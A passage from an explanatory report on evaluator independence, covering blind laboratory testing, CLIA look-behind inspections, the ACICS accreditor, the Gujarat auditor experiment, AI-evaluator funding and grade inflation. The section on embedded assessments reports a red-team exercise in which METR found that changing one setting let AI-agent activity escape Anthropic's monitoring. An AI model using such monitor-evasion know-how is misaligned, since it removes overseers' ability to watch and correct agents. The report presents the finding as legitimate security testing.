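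A blind test removes the temptation because the organiser has an ordinary customer submit a prepared sample as if it were routine. When American employers were starting to test workers for drugs, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that open tests were more common than blind ones. Laboratories did well on open tests, with one programme putting the accuracy of its 465 participants at 94.9 percent. Only about half the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in any programme.

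Blind tests had already produced very different results. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, reported on 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics. The Centers for Disease Control had the clinics submit prepared urine samples as though they came from patients. Individual laboratories missed from 11 to 94 percent of the samples containing barbiturates and from 0 to 100 percent of those containing cocaine. False alarms were generally less common, but the worst laboratory reported methadone in 66 percent of the samples that had none. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories take greater care with samples they know to be tests.

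The contrast with 94.9 percent exaggerates the effect of secrecy, because the two figures come from different laboratories and samples. Laboratories that volunteer for a programme may be better to begin with, and the ranges for the 13 show the extremes, not the typical laboratory. A fairer comparison would send similar samples to the same laboratories both openly and blind. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, used that design with 50 commercial laboratories while helping to develop guidelines for accrediting them. They added drugs at the concentrations that casual use would produce, since very strong samples would be too easy, and left some samples drug-free, since only those can reveal false positives.

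Forensic laboratories have taken up the idea more recently. The Houston Forensic Science Center's quality division invents cases and slips them into the ordinary workload. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl and colleagues, 2020) reports that the division submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields from toxicology to firearms. Analysts completed 901 and spotted only 51 as tests. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 prints from 144 invented cases in the fingerprint section and reports that examiners matched none to the wrong person.

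Blind testing does not always expose a scandal. Houston is not typical, since it chose to test itself this way and its own staff prepared the tests, but its record shows that a laboratory can run blind tests for years without analysts recognising many of them. The main obstacle is practical. Testing a water laboratory takes only a cooperative customer to send in a bottle, but faking a burglary takes a case number, a plausible police report and fingerprints from a volunteer. Testing AI evaluators this way would require a developer willing to submit a doctored model.

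Besides measurement, blind samples test how a laboratory receives and labels samples and reports results. The laboratory may give a sample special handling at these stages if it knows the sample is a test. But even a good blind score does not rule out that a laboratory gives flattering results to customers who want them, as some American cannabis laboratories have done. To detect this, the organiser's sample would have to look as if it came from such a customer.

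### Inspecting after the inspector

CLIA also includes a check on the accreditors. At the end of 2021, the United States had 323,086 certified medical laboratories, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). Most perform only simple tests and are not routinely inspected. Of the rest, about 18,000 had chosen inspection by a state agency, and 15,192 had chosen one of seven private accreditors. If the accreditor approves a laboratory, the government deems it to have met the federal requirements.

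The law therefore requires the government to inspect a sample of these laboratories again. CMS calls this a validation survey, but "look-behind inspection" is a clearer name. Accreditors send CMS their schedules and update them every month. According to CMS's manual, federal and state officials then choose laboratories of different sizes, in urban and rural areas, with each accreditor represented in proportion to its share of the state's accredited laboratories. The sample is planned rather than random, and officials avoid laboratories that had a look-behind inspection in the previous cycle.

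A state inspector must arrive within 90 days of the accreditor's visit and examine the whole laboratory. She must not read the accreditor's findings until she has finished. Laboratories generally get advance notice of these inspections, about a week according to CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists. A laboratory that refuses the inspection loses its deemed status and faces a full federal review.

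CMS then compares the two sets of findings. It looks only at serious faults, known as condition-level deficiencies, which harm or could harm the accuracy of patients' results. A case counts as a disparity if the state inspector found such a fault, and the accreditor did not note it even though it was probably there when the accreditor visited. The *disparity rate* is the number of such cases divided by the number of look-behind inspections. If the rate is 20 percent or more over a year, CMS must reconsider whether the accreditor still deserves its approval.

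The disparity rate is a percentage of all the laboratories rechecked, though it is easy to mistake for the share of serious faults that an accreditor misses. Suppose inspectors recheck 100 of an accreditor's laboratories and find serious faults at 15. If the accreditor missed all 15, its disparity rate is still only 15 percent, which is below the threshold. When most laboratories are good, even a very poor accreditor can have a low rate. The threshold would be more informative if CMS also published the proportion of faulty laboratories that each accreditor had identified.

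The latest published results cover fiscal year 2021, when inspectors carried out 29 look-behinds. CMS had suspended look-behinds during the pandemic, from March 2020 to September 2021.

| Accreditor | Accredited laboratories | Look-behinds | Serious faults missed | Published disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College of American Pathologists | 6,677 | 11 | 0 | None |
| COLA | 5,930 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
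| The Joint Commission | 2,119 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Four smaller accreditors | 466 | 0 | – | None |

COLA's zero is therefore the only current figure, and it is based on 16 laboratories. An accreditor with a true rate of 17 percent would have about a one in twenty chance of getting zero from a sample of that size. One of the 16 laboratories had serious faults, which COLA had also noted. Inspectors cited one laboratory accredited by the College of American Pathologists for serious faults, but CMS removed that survey "for administrative purposes". The next report will cover 2022 to 2024 and should be more informative.

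According to CAP Today, the College's disparity rate was normally under 10 percent but reached 17 percent in fiscal year 2013, based on 103 laboratories. That was close to the threshold, but CMS still reapproved the College for six years.

### What GAO found

GAO examined a larger set of look-behinds, from 1999 to 2003. In 64 of 1,371 cases, or about 5 percent, state inspectors found serious faults that an accreditor had missed. The figure is an average across accreditors and does not show how many faults they caught.

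In some of these inspections, the state inspector visited at the same time as the accreditor's, so they were not really look-behinds. CMS considered the joint visits a chance for the inspectors to learn from each other, and its guidance encouraged them to discuss their findings before meeting the laboratory's staff. GAO objected that the joint visits rarely uncovered anything. They produced 6 of the 64 cases, and independent visits produced the other 58.

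That comparison is weaker than it looks because CMS could not say how many of the 1,371 visits were joint. Two large accreditors put the share at 9 and 11 percent for slightly later years, and another put it at 33 percent. If the true share was around 10 percent, 6 cases out of 64 is about what we would expect if joint and independent visits were equally good at finding missed faults.

GAO had much better evidence from a parallel programme in which federal inspectors check state inspectors, because it knew the total numbers of independent and joint visits. Federal inspectors found missed serious faults in 13 of 274 independent visits and 1 of 826 joint visits, so independent visits were nearly 40 times as likely to find one. State inspectors may have been more careful with a federal colleague beside them, or the two may have settled their differences before writing anything down. In either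 case, the joint visits did not measure how state inspectors worked on an ordinary day. The independent figure, just under 5 percent, suggests that state inspectors were not obviously better than the private accreditors they were checking.

GAO recommended that almost all look-behinds of accreditors be independent, and CMS replied that they already were. For hospitals and other health facilities, however, CMS has been testing a method in which observers score the accreditor's team as it works, without a second inspection. CMS resumed the trial in fiscal year 2024. Observers can judge an inspector's skill this way, but GAO's figures give reason to doubt that the scores represent everyday performance.

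Other weaknesses lay in the inspectors and in federal oversight. Officials told GAO that inspectors might hesitate to cite faults because they saw their job as teaching laboratories rather than policing them. The College of American Pathologists relied on volunteers from neighbouring laboratories and encouraged them to take training, but did not require it. CMS was late in checking that accreditors' rules were as strict as the federal ones. COLA's review was about three years overdue. The Joint Commission changed its requirements in January 2004, but CMS did not begin a thorough review until early 2005. It found several critical areas in which the new requirements were too weak. CMS blamed a shortage of staff. Laboratory fees had left the programme with a surplus of about $70 million, but a limit on the department's headcount kept CMS from hiring.

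One inexpensive remedy, a poster explaining how to file complaints about quality, did seem to work. GAO reported that complaints doubled at one accreditor after its laboratories had to display the poster. Staff can report problems that inspectors miss because they also see how the laboratory operates between inspections.

In June 2026 CMS issued a rule that tightens its oversight of health-care accreditors, with new disparity measures and public plans for those that fall short. The rule does not apply to laboratory accreditors, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* (2026).

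### What an accredited laboratory can still get wrong

An accreditor vouches for a laboratory's competence within its accredited scope, not for any single result. An analyst may swap two bottles the day after a flawless assessment. A laboratory that performs a million tests a year and gets 99.9 percent of them right will issue 1,000 wrong results, and each of those reports can carry the accreditor's logo.

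The laboratory may also accurately measure a misleading sample. Water that has stood overnight in old pipes usually contains more lead than water from a tap that has been running for five minutes. If the town's engineer ran the tap first, the laboratory's 48 might be accurate for that sample but understate the lead in water that has stood in the pipes. Unless the laboratory was also responsible for sampling, nobody assessed how he filled the bottle.

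A careful town would check that the laboratory's scope of accreditation includes lead in drinking water, consider the uncertainty as well as the measured value, and ask how the laboratory did in recent proficiency tests. If the result is as close to the limit as 48 ± 5, the town should also take a fresh sample and send half to a second laboratory.

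## What happens when evaluators depend on those they evaluate?

A laboratory that measures lead accurately can still distort a result to keep a customer. *Capture* is a persistent bias in an evaluator's or accreditor's judgement towards the interests of those it judges, or of a government that controls it. It doesn't require bribes or even conscious dishonesty. An analyst's work as a whole will be biased, without her lying, if she often has two defensible ways to score a test and nearly always chooses the one her client would prefer.

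### Routes to capture

Suppose a small firm tests AI models for three developers, each of which supplies a third of its income. The firm depends on these fees, as a college accreditor depends on membership dues. The fees become a threat because a developer that dislikes one report can hire another firm for the next. If every developer had to pay a fixed sum and a third party chose the evaluator, the firm could earn the same income with much less reason to please anyone.

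Staff can also bias the firm toward a developer. A tester may hope to work for a developer soon, or may have recently left one and now be judging former colleagues. Even without such job changes, testers and developers may have studied together and come to agree about which dangers matter. If so, they will probably overlook the same ones.

A developer can also decide which version of a model the firm sees, for how long, and with which internal records. The firm may then report accurately on a misleading sample, like the laboratory that received water from a tap the engineer had already run.

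These forms of dependence need different remedies. Changing who pays a tester won't stop the tester from sharing the developer's assumptions, and barring testers from joining the developer's staff won't give them access to records the developer withheld.

### The accreditor of Corinthian and ITT

The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) was the largest nationally recognised accreditor of for-profit colleges in the United States. Its members included two big chains that have since closed, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. HuffPost's *How For-Profit Colleges Stay In Business Despite Terrible Track Record* found that ten of its 15 board members came from the industry, including executives of both chains. ProPublica's *Who's Regulating For-Profit Schools?* found that two-thirds of the commissioners who had served since 2010 had worked as executives of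 for-profit colleges while on the council.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Corinthian for advertising "bogus job prospects" and collecting debts illegally, and won an order for $530 million. Yet none of Corinthian's 59 campuses lost its ACICS accreditation, according to Ithaka S+R's *The Problems of Accreditation of For-Profit Institutions*. ACICS even put one campus on its "honor roll" a few months before the Education Department forced the chain to shut, ProPublica reports.

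Albert Gray, who ran ACICS, argued that government investigations of colleges it accredited were only allegations. ProPublica's *Who Keeps Billions of Taxpayer Dollars Flowing to For-Profit College?* quotes him as saying that until the investigations produced results, "we don't have any evidence to take any kind of action". But an accreditor can gather its own evidence, for instance by phoning graduates to ask whether they have the jobs that the college claims. The Center for American Progress (2016) found that ACICS did too little to verify such claims. ACICS also used weaker measures of student outcomes than other accreditors did, and set lower thresholds.

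ACICS had a financial reason to overlook problems at the colleges it accredited. More than half of the federal money those colleges had collected since 2013 went to colleges under government investigation, according to BuzzFeed's *$6 Billion in Federal Funds Go to Schools Under Investigation*. If dues rose with a college's size, ACICS would probably have lost much of its income by expelling them all. It approved some sanctions against ITT in April 2016, the year after the Securities and Exchange Commission charged the company with fraud.

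The board's membership doesn't prove that capture caused all this. HuffPost found the board of another large accreditor of for-profit colleges similarly full of industry executives, but the Center for American Progress ranked ACICS last among major accreditors for student outcomes. So dependence on the industry was not enough to make an accreditor as bad as ACICS. Some of its colleges' poor results may also reflect the students they enrolled, although ACICS itself chose the low thresholds.

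Removing ACICS took nearly six years. On 22 September 2016, a senior Education Department official ended the recognition that let ACICS make colleges eligible for federal student aid, according to Cooley's *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS* (2016). Education Secretary John King rejected an appeal. ACICS sued, and a federal judge ordered the Department to consider new evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Education. The Trump administration restored recognition in 2018, BestColleges' *College Accreditor ACICS to Shut Down* (2022) reports.

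In June 2021 the Department's senior official ended ACICS's recognition again, in a letter from the U.S. Department of Education (2021) that cited a compliance report and three separate inquiries. ACICS replied that politics had tainted the whole process, according to Career Education Review's *ACICS Files Appeal to the Secretary of Education*. The complaint has some force, because ACICS's fortunes did change with the administration, but it had accredited 59 Corinthian campuses, a fact that did not depend on who was in office. The deputy secretary upheld the decision in August 2022. The next month ACICS (2022) announced that it would dissolve, while maintaining that it had substantially met the criteria. By then it accredited 44 colleges, down from hundreds.

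### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

ACICS is a single case, and we cannot know how it would have acted with a different board. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence of how dependence affects an evaluator's reports.

From 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strong on paper. The state pollution board certified the audit teams and reviewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

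Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that auditors often skipped the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study. With the board's help, the researchers then changed the rules for 233 factories, chosen at random from 473 in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

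Each of the 233 factories had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and sampled the same pollutants at the same places.

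In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of the factories that still chose their own auditors, so the researchers could judge both systems by the same standard. These estimates combine five water pollutants and three air pollutants.

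| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform thus cut false reports of compliance by about 81 percent. The pattern of the readings also suggests how auditors had cheated. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors chosen by factories reported only 7 percent of readings above the limit, while the engineers reported 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of those auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where a factory appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range, which suggests that the cluster did not come from factories tuning their equipment to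 stay just under the limit.

The researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories, mainly because they discharged less into the water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

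The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the improvement, probably because the board was much more likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when a reading was over ten times the limit. Factories that expected little punishment had little reason to clean up, even if their auditor was honest. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

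### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from random assignment, the central pool or the re-measurement, because the researchers introduced all three together. They had too few factories to test each separately, and they doubted that the parts would work alone. A factory could secretly top up a randomly assigned auditor's fee if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who faced checks but needed factories to hire him would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

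The evidence for the accuracy bonus is somewhat better, because the bonus began a year later. The pollution auditors reported at reformed factories had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started, while reports elsewhere hardly changed. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so some other change at the start of that year could have caused the jump. There are also hints that re-measurement mattered by itself. When engineers visited ordinary factories late in the experiment, audit firms that had just seen a client re-measured began to report more accurately at such factories.

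The experiment does rule out the possibility that better auditors volunteered for the reform. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new rules. Higher fees alone are also an unlikely cause. The reform raised the average fee by only 21,000 rupees, while measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than filing a made-up report. An auditor who cared only about money and feared no checks would have kept the higher fee and continued to invent numbers.

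The Gujarat experiment therefore supports a pooled fund for AI evaluation only in combination with re-measurement. It also gives reason to doubt that accreditation prevents capture, since the auditors who filed false reports held valid certificates and the three-year limit was already in force.

### What AI evaluators need from developers

AI evaluators depend on developers for much of their funding, access to models and permission to publish. Their funding comes from both philanthropy and developers' payments, according to Brundage and colleagues. Because developers take part voluntarily, an evaluator that wants access to the next model has to stay on good terms with its developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that this may put evaluators under unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access. Financial auditors face similar pressure, but the law requires companies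 to have an audit, so a client that dismisses its auditor must find another.

Publication terms vary widely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators also could not query the model involved. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish a broader report on risk without their approval, although that report does not mark every place where context is missing.

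Both reports contained unwelcome findings, so these evaluators were evidently not just telling developers what they wanted to hear. Outsiders would find it harder to know how often an evaluator has softened a conclusion, because a softened report about a dangerous model may look exactly like an honest report about a fairly safe one. The engineers in Gujarat could tell the difference because they took their own samples. To check an AI evaluation this way, an outsider would need the developer's permission to use the same model and tools.

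### Who else could pay?

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer. Each removes some pressure, but most would leave or create another.

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the evaluator | What could still bend the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer wants to keep the developer as a customer |
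| Businesses that use the model | The businesses, alone or as a group | The developer still controls access |
| All developers, through a levy | An industry body or independent administrator | Developers may dominate the body |
| A pool that a regulator runs | The regulator | Officials may have political aims |

Brundage and colleagues single out insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate report. That reason is strongest for losses the insurer would have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no direct financial interest in whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion, and governments worry most about the largest disasters. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model because there is so little evidence about how the alternatives perform.

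Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more definite. They would require developers, and later companies that use AI in their own services, to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would assign the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the work, and a committee would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. A developer could object that an evaluator lacked a qualification or had a documented conflict of interest, but could not choose a replacement.

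The administrator would pay the evaluator for completing each agreed stage, regardless of the findings. It would also keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve is the closest the plan comes to Gujarat's re-measurement, and is probably the plan's most valuable feature. But Gujarat's engineers checked a random fifth of readings, whereas the administrator would release this money only in response to particular risks or gaps in the evidence. The plan also provides for random reviews of evaluators' work, but a reviewer who reads the file may not notice that a test was too easy.

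The proposal would also limit developers' control over information. Before starting, the evaluator would write down what it needed, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. If the developer still held something back, the evaluator could formally report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer might pass by hiding records that would have led the evaluator to fail it.

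All this requires many institutions, including a body to designate evaluators, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority and organisations to certify individual testers, and most of them don't exist. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the most advanced AI, and the new institutions would need to hire from the same group. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so they may underestimate how burdensome their scheme would be for everyone else.

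### Moving in with the developer

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. The evaluator can read internal documents, question staff and test the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat its monitoring. METR found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so much of that activity could escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to the finished model could not have found it. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood spent six days on site instead of the planned two because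 they needed to clear up questions and limitations in earlier versions of their report.

Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, since a company's internal systems change all the time. But an evaluator who eats lunch with the same engineers for two years may find it harder to write that they have been careless. The authors recognise this and suggest several remedies:

- An evaluation organisation could rotate its staff between reviews, but each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems again, and the organisation may have nobody to send.
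- A cooling-off period could stop evaluators from going straight to a job with the developer they assessed or one of its rivals. That might put off good recruits.
- Evaluators could disclose financial, professional and personal ties. This is cheaper than banning everyone who has worked for a developer, which would exclude many of the people who understand the technology.
- Colleagues who do not work at the developer's offices could review the findings from time to time.

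The last of these looks especially promising, as long as the outside colleagues form their own view first. Joint inspections of medical laboratories rarely found faults that had been missed, and an outside reviewer who only discusses a draft with the embedded team may be just as inclined to agree.

Under all of these measures, the developer can still choose its evaluator or end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for a government regulator, not the plant. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who see the trend as a step towards evaluation on developers' terms.

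Publication could be another weak point. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator controlling the text. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. They also discuss, but do not recommend, an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. It might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would lose the reports it most needs to see.

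Embedding therefore greatly improves what an evaluator can find out but does rather little to ensure that it reports its findings. The case for embedding is strongest if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. Until that happens, a short embedded visit with firm publication rights may deserve more trust than a permanent placement without those rights.

### Shared beliefs

Even an evaluator with secure funding and full access may share the developer's outlook. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and that many people in these groups have friends and ideas in common. The result could be a "monoculture" in which everyone tests for the same few dangers.

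Such beliefs can push a verdict in either direction. A tester who thinks AI may soon escape human control could read an ambiguous result as a warning, while one who thinks such fears are silly could dismiss it as a glitch. If both concentrate on weapons and runaway systems, neither may check whether a chatbot gives bad advice to people claiming unemployment benefit. Kalkar and colleagues believe the field has neglected everyday harms like this. Their concern is reasonable, but it is also a view about which risks matter, so their own approach would need the same scrutiny.

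Financial conflicts are easier to manage, since an evaluator can disclose her shares in a developer and withdraw from the case. But she can't disclose an assumption she doesn't know she holds, and a rule against political opinions would disqualify everyone. Kalkar and colleagues ask instead that an evaluator's opinions not settle the result in advance. She would record her questions and methods before testing and label anything she added later as exploratory. Lawmakers, not evaluators, would decide which risks call for an evaluation.

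Writing down the plan would make it harder to drop an inconvenient test, but it wouldn't help if the plan overlooked something. To catch omissions, an accreditor could recruit assessors who disagree with one another, or send the same plan to a security specialist and a consumer advocate and ask each what is missing. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts need more research. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has shown which safeguards work.

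### When client payment works

Clients often pay for honest assessments, so it isn't always necessary to find another source of funding for evaluators. A bank that hires specialists to break into its own network usually wants to find the security flaws before a thief does. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their medicines, but they can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient regulator.

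Reputation can also help. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They also suggest that evaluators have better incentives where a few large firms dominate the market, presumably because a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal. But they add that American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid a few well-known agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount.

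Having clients pay their evaluators seems most likely to work when a wrong answer would hurt the client. Otherwise, someone else must be able to check the answer and punish a false one. It also helps if the evaluator has enough clients that losing any one of them would do it little harm, and if a client can't hide a bad report and order another. These conditions fit the cases above, although no study has tested them separately.

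Some AI evaluation meets the most important of these conditions. A developer that invites testers to attack its monitoring has good reason to want the truth, and Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings. A report meant to reassure regulators or the public is different, because other people may bear much of the harm if it is wrong. Frontier developers are also few, so losing one client can hurt an evaluator badly. Outsiders can seldom repeat the evaluator's tests. A developer could still pay for such a report, but it should not choose the evaluator, and someone independent of both should repeat a random sample of the tests.

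## Why do grades and test results drift upward?

American college grades have risen for more than half a century, even though students do not hire their examiners as Gujarat's factories did. The average grade rose from about 2.4 on a four-point scale in 1960, a little above a C+, to about 3.0, or a B, in 2006 (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014, *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*). Rojstaczer and Healy (2010), in *Grading in American Colleges and Universities*, put the rise at roughly 0.1 points per decade. In 2011 they found that 43 percent of letter grades were A's, up from 15 percent in 1960 (KUNC, 2011, *Study*).

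*Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) used four nationally representative samples and found that in the decades after 1972, grades rose in high schools but generally fell at four-year colleges. This may differ from other accounts partly because many of them trace the rise to the 1960s, when instructors hesitated to fail young men who might then be drafted for Vietnam. National surveys also show a later increase. First-year college grades averaged 2.44 for students due to finish high school in 1992 and 2.65 for those due to finish in 2004.

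A's rose from 24 percent of Harvard's undergraduate grades in 2005 to 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, a report by the college's dean of undergraduate education (Claybaugh, 2025).

### Better work, easier marking or different choices

Grades can rise because students do better work, because instructors mark the same work more generously, or because the mix of students and courses changes. Only more generous marking is clearly *grade inflation*, a rise that better work doesn't explain. Changes in the mix are harder to classify. A college's average should rise if it admits stronger students, but it also rises if the same students move from strict courses to lenient ones, even though no instructor has changed how she marks.

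The best way to separate these causes is to compare students who took the same exam. *Lower Bars, Higher College GPAs* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) examines a public college where everyone took the same core courses. In two science courses, nine of the 12 final exams set between 2001 and 2012 were identical to an exam from another year. Students who entered a year later received 0.053 grade points more, on average, for the same exam score. At that rate, grades would rise by about half a point in a decade. Easier marking is probably the explanation, although later students may have done better on coursework that the exam did not capture.

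It is also the more likely explanation nationally. As more young people went to college, the average math score of those enrolling fell slightly. Full-time students' study time also fell, from 40 hours a week in the 1960s to 27 in 2003. At nine large public universities, differences in students' backgrounds and test scores explained only about a quarter of the rise in first-year grades.

Bar and Zussman (2005), in *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, found that the average grade in Cornell's arts and sciences college rose by nearly 0.08 points between 2000 and 2004. Stronger students, as measured by admission test scores, accounted for a little under 0.03 of that. A rough simulation suggested that students switching to lenient courses could add another 0.02. A good part of the rise could therefore have happened without anyone grading more leniently.

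Harvard's evidence is mixed too. Students reported 6.3 hours of work outside class per course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, so some may have earned their better grades. But nearly all the faculty Claybaugh's office surveyed thought grades no longer matched the quality of the work.

Generative AI can improve students' work even when the students haven't learned more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university from 2018 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and coding, relative to courses with little. The increase was larger where homework counted for more, which suggests that AI was doing some of the homework. More learning should have raised grades whether a course relied on homework or on supervised exams.

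### Why each grader is a little generous

Suppose a university awards 10,000 A's a year. A professor who gives five more pleases five students, and no employer will notice. If 500 professors do the same, there are 2,500 extra A's and every A is worth less. A professor who then returns to strict marking penalises her own students without restoring the value of the grade.

In *What Are Grades Made Of?*, Achen and Courant (2009) argue that grading a little more softly than expected does an instructor no harm and makes students happy. In *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, Yang and Yip (2003) describe the same problem between universities. Each university gains when inflated grades help its weaker graduates get better jobs, and it ignores the damage to the reputation of good grades in general.

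About half the faculty surveyed at Harvard said they could not award the grades that students had earned. Many fear bad student evaluations, which can affect promotion. Harvard's analysis found that grades only weakly predict those evaluations. Wellesley offers a better test, because a rule there forced some departments to grade harder but not others. Professors' ratings in the affected departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, and the share of students who strongly recommended their professor dropped by about five percentage points, from 61 percent. Professors therefore have some reason to worry that harder grading will hurt their evaluations, though perhaps less than they think.

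### How grades can mislead employers who expect inflation

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) explains why grade inflation can continue even after employers learn to discount an A. An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument.

Suppose a school has 100 students a year. In one year out of three, 60 are good; in the other years, only 30 are. Employers would pay $80,000 for a student they knew to be good and $40,000 for one they knew to be mediocre. They can see how many A's the school gives but not how many good students it has. The school cares about all its graduates' pay, but it gives good students' pay three times as much weight, perhaps because good students bring in donations and prestige.

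1. If employers believed every A, they would pay $80,000 to anyone who had one. In a weak year, the school could give 60 A's instead of 30, and 30 mediocre students would each gain $40,000 at no cost to the good ones.
2. If the school did this in every weak year, employers would learn that a third of its A's were undeserved and would cut their offers to about $66,700. The loss to the good students would then matter more to the school than the gain to the mediocre ones, so it would rather be honest.
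3. The balance lies in between, with the school inflating in half of its weak years. A quarter of the A's in years with 60 of them are then undeserved, and employers offer $70,000. In a weak year, inflation costs 30 good students $10,000 each, which the school counts as $900,000. It gains 30 mediocre students $30,000 each, also $900,000. The school has no reason to inflate more or less often.

Employers pay the right amount on average, but they can no longer tell which A's are deserved. The school also loses, because its 60 good students earn $70,000 instead of $80,000 in strong years, and it gains nothing in weak years to make up for that. It would be better off if it could commit to honest grading, but employers can't check whether it keeps such a promise.

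Grade inflation can also spread from one school to another. If the quality of students at two schools tends to rise and fall together, many A's at one school make many A's at the other more believable. But schools have less reason to inflate grades if employers sometimes catch it. Chan, Li and Suen (2005), in an earlier draft, suggest that this is why physicists mark harder than sociologists, since an employer can more easily show that a physics graduate doesn't know the subject.

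The model explains why grades are too high, but not why they keep rising. A continuing rise requires something that changes over time, such as pressure from students who pay more and expect more. Not every economist is convinced that grade inflation is harmful overall. An article on VoxEU discusses a model by Boleslavsky and Cotton in which schools that are free to inflate grades also invest more in teaching, and employers can end up better off even though grades are less informative. This result depends on the extra investment being large enough, and evidence that study time has fallen is some reason to doubt that it is.

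Chan and colleagues also apply their reasoning to financial auditors. An auditor that declares a risky company healthy keeps that client, but its approval then helps its sound clients less. An AI evaluator would face the same trade-off if outsiders could see its verdicts but not how many of the systems it tested were safe.

### Three attempts to stop it

Starting in autumn 2004, Wellesley College capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, a B+. A professor with an exceptional class could write to the administration to justify a higher average. Economics and most science departments already met the cap, so Butcher and colleagues could compare them with the departments that had to lower their grades.

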